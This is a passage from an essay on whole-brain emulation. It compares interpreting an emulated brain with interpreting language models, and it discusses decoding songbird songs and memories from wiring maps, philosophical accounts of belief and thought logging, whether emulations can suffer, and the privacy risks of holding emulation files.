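Researchers could run the same kind of test on an emulation with more control than they have over a laboratory animal. They could save the emulation's state and the seed for its random numbers, then run it from that point with and without a change to one cell, knowing that nothing else differed. They could also switch off plasticity for the test. In a living brain, plasticity may let other regions take over the work of a damaged one, which makes the effects of injuries hard to interpret.

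Even so, researchers couldn't test every combination of neurons. Suppose they had a million copies of a human emulation and could test the effect of silencing neurons once per second on each copy. Testing all 86 billion neurons individually would take about a day. But two neurons that can stand in for each other might show no effect until both are silenced, and testing all 3.7 × 10²¹ or so pairs would take more than 100 million years. Researchers would need a theory about which pairs to test, and they would also have to justify experimenting on a million copies of a person.

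Constant feedback between neurons would make it harder to draw an attribution graph of an emulated brain. While a language model is choosing a word, signals only move forward through its layers, so its graph has no loops. In a brain, two neurons can keep affecting each other. A graph can handle this by giving each neuron a new entry at every time step, but with one-millisecond steps, one second of activity in a human brain would need 8.6 × 10¹³ entries. A dictionary of features might greatly reduce that number, if brains turn out to have sparse features that people can label.

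Artificial networks share some of this difficulty. Many older designs have internal loops, and a language model has a loop through its own text, because it reads what it has written before choosing each new word. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a network without internal loops can imitate one that has them, but only for as many steps as it has layers. After that, it has to write something down to continue, whereas a person can keep thinking without speaking.

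The J-lens would need substantial changes to work on a brain with spiking neurons. It relies on small changes in activity having small, roughly proportional effects, but a slight rise in a neuron's voltage may do nothing or may cause a whole extra spike. If the brain is chaotic, that spike could soon alter activity everywhere, and an average of such effects might be meaningless except over brief intervals. Researchers would also have to decide what to use instead of words. They could calculate which activity makes an emulated person likely to say "spider", but this would miss much of what people have in mind, such as pictures and intended movements.

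Chemical signals are a bigger problem for explaining an emulated brain than for recording it. An emulation would store the concentration of each neuromodulator, and a diagram could show it as one item with arrows to every cell it affects. But a change in concentration can switch a circuit to a different way of working. Researchers might freeze the concentrations, much as Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention, and get a clear diagram of what a circuit does while the emulated person is calm. The diagram wouldn't explain how the person became frightened, or what the circuit would do then.

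Language models have only a rough equivalent of the brain's many timescales. Attention gives a model direct access to exactly what it computed thousands of words earlier, so a researcher can trace an influence straight to its source. In a brain, the researcher would have to follow slowly fading chemical traces, like those behind delayed taste aversion, through every step in between.

Changes in the brain's connections would be the hardest thing to work around. Researchers could hold an emulation's connections fixed during a test, like the weights of a finished language model. That would help them explain how a person uses what she already knows, but not how she learns. To explain learning, they would have to compare copies saved at different times, and a dictionary made from one copy might not fit the next.

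The same problem arises when engineers train an artificial network further. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After the training, reactions such as concern for safety appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading a user's message. The J-lens could show this change because the vocabulary stayed the same. A person who learns a trade or a language, however, acquires concepts that her earlier copy had no words for.

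## Whether memories, beliefs and experiences could be read from an emulation

Somebody who wanted to know what an emulated person had learned could read her stored file without running it, record the emulation while it ran, or simply ask her. For the woman whom a dog bit when she was four, these approaches would establish different things:

| Approach | What it could establish | How it could fail |
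|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | Whether anything in her brain links dogs with being hurt, even if she never thinks about it | Nobody may know how to interpret the connections |
| Recording the running emulation | Which cells respond when she sees a dog, and which of them make her cross the street | A memory that nothing activates won't show up |
| Asking her | What she remembers, in her own words | She may have forgotten, or she may lie or confabulate |

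An investigator could combine them. He could show her a dog, record which connections carry the signal that makes her cross the street, weaken those connections in a saved copy, and show the copy the same dog. If the copy walks past the dog without crossing, he has probably found what makes her afraid. He still wouldn't know whether a dog really bit her, because different experiences can leave similar connections. Her fear might have come from a story that her brother told her at bedtime.

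### Working out a song from a bird's wiring

Reading the file alone is the hardest of these, and the most specific proposal for doing it concerns a songbird. A male zebra finch sings one song, which repeats a motif lasting about half a second to a second. One class of neuron in a brain area called HVC drives the song, and each of these neurons fires a single burst per motif, with timing that varies by less than a millisecond. Seung (2009), in *Reading the Book of Memory*, proposed working out the order of the bursts from a wiring map, without recording any activity.

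He started from a theory that these neurons form a chain, in which each one excites the next like a falling domino. A neuron's position in HVC appears to have nothing to do with when it fires, so nobody could see the order in a picture of the tissue. But if the theory is right, the connections contain it. Suppose a scan finds five neurons with these connections:

A → D, C → E, D → C, E → B

A, D, C, E, B is the only order in which every connection points one place forward, so it predicts when each neuron fires. Real wiring would probably include some connections that point backwards or skip ahead, so a computer would have to search for the order in which most connections are short and point forward. Seung tried this on an artificial chain after shuffling its neurons, and the program found an order good enough to make the chain visible again. It found no good order for a network with the same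 number of connections placed at random.

The method could miss a real chain. If HVC contained strong connections pointing forward and many weak ones pointing backward, a map showing only which neurons connect would hide the chain. The reader would have to estimate the strength of the connections from the size and number of the synapses. Too many missing connections would also hide the chain. The chain theory may also be wrong, since in a rival model the order comes from signals from outside HVC.

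A reader who knew the correct order of bursts in HVC still couldn't tell what the song sounds like. HVC drives a second area, which drives the motor neurons that control the voice. Two finches could have identical chains and sing different songs, because the same link could lead to different muscles in each bird. To work out how a burst affects the sound, a reader would have to follow the connections out of HVC and know what each muscle does.

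Researchers have done only part of this. Kornfeld, Benezra and colleagues (2017), in *EM connectomics reveals axonal target variation in a sequence-generating network*, found wiring in HVC that is consistent with chains, but did not decode a song from it. *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird* used recordings from hundreds of HVC neurons to find rules for which inputs reach which classes of cell. These rules describe zebra finches in general, so they don't reveal what a particular finch sings. A 2026 conference abstract, *Connectome Analysis Methods for a Neural Circuit Central to Imitation Learning*, describes a plan to map another part of the songbird brain at two stages of learning. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Circuits of Birdsong*, researchers don't clearly understand how wiring encodes even the simplest learned behaviours.

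### A prize for decoding a memory

Aspirational Neuroscience, a community of neuroscientists, has offered $100,000 to the first group to decode a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synapses. Its founder, Kenneth Hayworth, is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which hopes that preserved brains will be revived or uploaded. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) described the evidence that connections and synapse sizes encode memories as compelling but "nowhere near sufficient" to prove it.

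What counts as non-trivial is partly a matter of judgement. In *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, Zeleznikow-Johnston says that scars that reveal an old brain injury wouldn't count, because a reader could learn so little from them about the animal's behaviour or experience. A finch's song or the route a rat had learned through a maze would count.

The group has also given smaller awards for partial progress. One went to a study that found a linear relationship between a synapse's size and its strength. Another went to a study which found that, in mice that had learned to fear something, the neurons involved in the memory were more strongly connected to one another than to unrelated neurons. That is good evidence about where a memory is. But someone who found such a group of cells in an unfamiliar mouse would know only that it had learned something, not whether it feared a tone, a smell or a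 person.

In December 2025 the main prize was still on offer. Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025) is a recorded panel discussion about it. In the discussion, Sven Dorkenwald, who helped to lead the FlyWire project, guessed that people would struggle to read any memory from a complete map of a mouse's brain. He thought flies were easier because their senses are only a few steps from the rest of the brain, which helps researchers to work out what a cell's activity is about. He also considered birdsong one of the easiest targets, although he doubted that HVC contains a simple chain.

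The panellists disagreed about what would count as success. Michał Januszewski of Google thought it would already be interesting to infer that a bird's song had four syllables and how long each lasted. Another panellist wanted researchers to distinguish several memories in the same animal, and was less interested in telling birds apart by their songs.

A matching test would be a reasonable place to start. The decoders would get brain scans of ten finches and recordings of their ten songs, and would try to pair each brain with its song. There are 3,628,800 possible pairings, so a perfect score would be very unlikely by luck. But picking a song from a list of ten is easier than working it out from the wiring alone, and reading a person's memories would be the harder kind of task, because nobody has a list of everything that might have happened to that person.

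Newer findings suggest that reading memories may require looking at whole networks. In August 2026, Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reported on a study that put mice into artificial hibernation, a state in which brains normally lose many connections. Long-lasting memories seemed to depend more on the overall pattern of connections than on many strong individual ones. If so, a list of a person's strongest synapses would be a poor guide to what they remember. The result might eventually help researchers narrow down which connections to examine, which Helene Schmidt, another member of the panel, said they need to do first. The connections that survive hibernation would be an obvious place to look.

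The survey described earlier found that neuroscientists are divided on whether a static map could reveal a specific memory even in principle. If nobody won the prize, that wouldn't settle the question, because the map might leave out whatever stores the memory, or it might be complete and the decoders might not know how to read it. An emulation could help show which was true. If an emulated rat ran the correct route through a virtual maze, its file would have to contain the route in some form, even if nobody could find it by looking.

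### Decoding thoughts from activity

Researchers can already read a little from the activity of living brains. They use a decoder, a program that learns to convert recorded activity into a description of what somebody is seeing, remembering or trying to say. To train one, they need many recordings for which they already know the correct description.

IEEE Spectrum describes a 2025 competition to decode the speech of a person who had lost the ability to speak because of a neurodegenerative disease. Entrants had to predict, from the patient's brain data, the sentences that the patient was attempting to say, and the entry with the fewest errors would win $5,000. The usual measure for this kind of task is the word error rate:

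(wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the true sentence

If someone tries to say "I want some cold water" and the decoder produces "I want cold walker", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the error rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. All mistakes count equally, so losing "not" raises the rate no more than losing "some".

Decoding memories is at a much earlier stage. USC Viterbi's *Unlocking the Brain's Filing Cabinet* (2025) reports that researchers used recordings from patients' brains to work out which category of image the patients were trying to remember. A category is much less specific than a memory. A decoder that has learned to recognise "animal" might respond when the woman remembers the bite, but it would respond just as well when she remembers a trip to the zoo.

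*Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2025) describes a decoder trained on the spikes of individual neurons, recorded while patients watched an audiovisual episode once. Each participant needed a separate model. *Neuroscientists just found a hidden "fingerprint" in human memory* (Dolan, November 2026) describes recordings in which electrical rhythms formed spirals and rings on the surface of the brain. These shapes varied with the stage of a memory task and with the letter the patient was looking at. Telling letters apart is useful evidence about how the brain handles them, but the experimenters had chosen the letters.

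Training a decoder on the same person matters because a cell that fires when one patient tries to say "water" has no exact counterpart in another patient, and electrodes never sit in quite the same places. This protects people to some extent, since training a decoder on someone's speech requires long recordings made with their cooperation.

An emulation would remove the shortage of data. If 1,000 copies of the woman each read aloud for an hour at 150 words a minute, they would produce 9 million words, along with the activity of every simulated cell. A decoder trained on this might be very accurate for words she is about to say. It could still fail for thoughts she doesn't put into words, because there would be no correct answers to train it on. She could describe those thoughts afterwards, but then the decoder would learn to predict her descriptions, including their mistakes.

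### Whether a belief has a place in the file

A decoder for words can't show what somebody believes, since people say things they don't believe and believe many things they never say. Around 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a now-classic argument for expecting that beliefs wouldn't have separate entries in the file.

For example, a very small network might classify three statements as true or false, with each statement represented by a pattern of four inputs. The network multiplies the inputs by weights of 1, −1, 3 and 1, respectively, adds up the results, and outputs "true" if the total is above zero.

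| Statement | Input pattern | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| That dog bites | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | True |
| The bus stops here | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | True |
| The shop is open | 1, 1, −1, −1 | −4 | False |

None of the four weights is the belief about the shop, because every answer uses all of them. Suppose the network now learns that the shop is open after all. Learning this one fact changes all four weights, to 3, 1, 1 and −1. The totals are then 4, 4 and 4, which is right for all three statements.

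This matters because people ordinarily treat beliefs as separate causes. The woman might believe both that the dog bites and that the shop across the street is open. Either would be a reason to cross, but we assume there is a fact about which one made her cross. If all her beliefs are stored together and all the connections take part in everything she does, it is hard to say what that fact could be. The argument's conclusion is that if brains work like this and beliefs have to be separate causes, then beliefs do not exist.

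The belief in this example does correspond to something in the file, a pattern spread across all the weights, and somebody who knew the input patterns could find it. The change in the weights was 2, 2, −2, −2, which is exactly twice the pattern for "The shop is open". The network's activity also differs depending on which statement it is evaluating. If the woman's brain were representing the dog and not the shop when she stepped off the kerb, that would be a decent reason to say that she crossed because of the dog.

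But I chose patterns that don't interfere with one another, and those in a brain might. There is some evidence that brains share cells between memories. *Newfound 'Switchboard' Helps the Brain Form New Memories Without Forgetting Older Ones* (NYU Langone Health, 2026) reports that in six mice, about a quarter of the memory cells in one part of the hippocampus acted as shared hubs. The same cells fired in different patterns for incoming and outgoing messages. This suggests that a list of the cells involved may not identify a memory, but the mice were running along a track, so the study provides little evidence about beliefs.

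The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued instead that a belief is a real pattern in what somebody does and needn't be a separate thing inside her. If we can predict the woman's movements by supposing that she thinks dogs are dangerous, then she believes it, however her brain stores the information. On this view, she can have the belief without a separate entry for it, just as she can have a sense of humour without one.

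I find this mostly convincing as an account of why people may go on talking about beliefs. It is less helpful for using the file to discover beliefs that her behaviour hasn't revealed. It also makes an emulation harder to distinguish from a good imitation. By this standard, a language model trained on her diary would have many of the same beliefs, as long as it behaved as though it had them.

### What a log of somebody's thoughts would need

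In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious target, which he calls thought logging. He has AI systems in mind, but he takes the problem from a 1974 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. He said this wasn't a real-life task because nobody has that much information about a brain. Somebody with an accurate emulation of Karl would come much closer to having it.

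Chalmers's example log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and then the move. Each entry combines a proposition (something that can be true or false) with an attitude towards it, such as believing or wanting it.

Reading a belief requires detecting both the proposition and the person's attitude towards it. A tool that detects only concepts might show that "kill" and "humans" are active, which fits both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". A tool that detects only the proposition "the dog is gone" can't show whether the person believes it, hopes for it or is only imagining it.

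A log also needs a rule for what to leave out. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the moon is cheese, along with endless similar statements. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. In a neural network, active judgements would be in the activity, while beliefs not in use would be in the weights. A log made by recording an emulation's activity would therefore miss most of what the person believes, and finding the rest would mean going back to the file or asking her.

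The hardest requirement is a theory of what makes a brain state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two main approaches. In the first, a state represents what normally causes it, so a cell that fires when dogs are present represents dogs. In the second, what a state represents depends on its effects, so the cell represents dogs if it makes the person behave in ways that suit the presence of a dog. The first works well for perception but has trouble explaining concepts such as democracy. The second explains those better but often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories now combine the two, but none is complete.

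Existing methods for language models meet only some of these requirements. Researchers have altered a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people to fly there to see it. But when asked which tower is in Rome, the altered model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the edit hadn't produced an ordinary belief. Other researchers trained decoders to read the state of a board game from a network's activity. When they changed that activity, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. More recent decoders can detect that a name and a country belong together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". The sparse dictionaries described earlier can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but they don't generally show what attitude the system takes to them.

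Training these decoders requires examples for which the correct answer is already known. Researchers can get the answer for a board game by looking at the board, but for a person they would need an independent way to find out what she believes. The obvious way is to ask her, but then any mistakes she makes about herself would be carried into the log.

Moving an emulation into a virtual world would also make its thoughts harder to interpret, because on many theories what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If the woman sees a dog in a virtual street, it is unclear whether she falsely believes that there is a real dog or truly believes that there is a virtual one. Chalmers suggests describing such thoughts in terms that depend only on what is inside the system, so the log might record "the barking animal in front of me". That should be enough to predict that she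 will cross the street.

### Whether an emulation is in pain

Chalmers thinks a log of conscious experiences would be harder still, because it would require a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to experience. A reader could use the files to check whether an emulation has the states that a particular theory links to experience, but not to determine which theory is right.

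People could agree about every number in a recording of the woman's emulated brain and still disagree about whether she feels pain. Suppose her virtual hand touches a hot stove. The recording shows that the signal reaches the part of her brain that handles touch, where cells pass it back and forth, but never reaches the parts that plan and speak. According to one theory, people experience only information that the brain makes widely available, so she feels nothing. According to another, feedback within the sensory areas is enough, so she feels pain. A biological naturalist would say that she feels nothing wherever the signal goes, because she isn't alive.

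Someone who gave these theories probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% would put the chance that she is in pain at 30% in the case just described, and at 70% if the signal spread to the rest of her brain and she cried out. The recording can therefore change the estimate, but no recording could reduce the 30% chance that an emulation cannot feel anything at all.

Asking the emulated person whether she feels anything wouldn't reduce the uncertainty either, because she would say the same things whether or not she did, as in the neuron-replacement thought experiment.

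Wrongly assuming that an emulation can't suffer is much worse than wrongly assuming that it can. The first mistake may badly hurt somebody, and perhaps thousands of copies at once, while the second wastes some effort and may mean giving up some experiments. If the copies are identical and in identical situations, presumably either all of them suffer or none does, so a 30% chance of pain is a 30% chance that they all suffer. A cautious builder would therefore assume that an emulation can suffer as much as the original could, at least until there was good evidence against it.

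Builders who accept that assumption could block the signals that normally cause pain, stop a run when they see signs of distress, and use parts of a brain instead of a whole one when that would answer their question. Each precaution has a drawback. For example, an emulation with blocked pain signals is no longer an accurate copy. The assumption gives less guidance for an emulated fly, because people don't know how much the original fly could suffer.

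An unfinished emulation could also be in severe pain without showing it, if its builders hadn't yet connected the neurons that control speech and movement. A recording of its neural activity might show the same patterns that accompany screaming in a working copy, so in this case reading the emulation would be a much better way to detect pain than watching its behavior.

### What a holder of the files could learn

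According to *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain*, Seung has argued that a map of a person's neural connections would capture every memory, skill and passion. Nobody has shown that, and the slow progress on birdsong suggests that having the map would reveal little at first. The article also says disorders such as autism and schizophrenia might be visible in a map, so an insurer or employer might learn something about a person's health long before anybody could read her memories.

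A file that runs reveals much more, because its holder doesn't need to decode anything. To get the woman's bank code, he could put a copy of her in front of a virtual cash machine and watch what she types. If the copy became suspicious, he could restore her from a save made before the attempt, so that she wouldn't remember it, and try a more convincing machine. The original woman might never learn of either attempt.

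He could also learn things she would refuse to tell anyone. In less than three hours, he could show her copy 10,000 photographs, one a second, and record which faces it recognised. With enough trials, he could train a decoder on the copy and use it on any other copy that hadn't changed much since. Today a patient can defeat a speech decoder by declining to take part in its training, but if an emulation refused, somebody could reload it and try again.

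Even if a person consents to having her emulation stored or read, her memories include the secrets of other people who have not consented. She might also agree to storage because nobody can interpret the file, and someone might develop a method twenty years later. If the contents leaked, she could not change what happened to her when she was four the way she could change a bank code.
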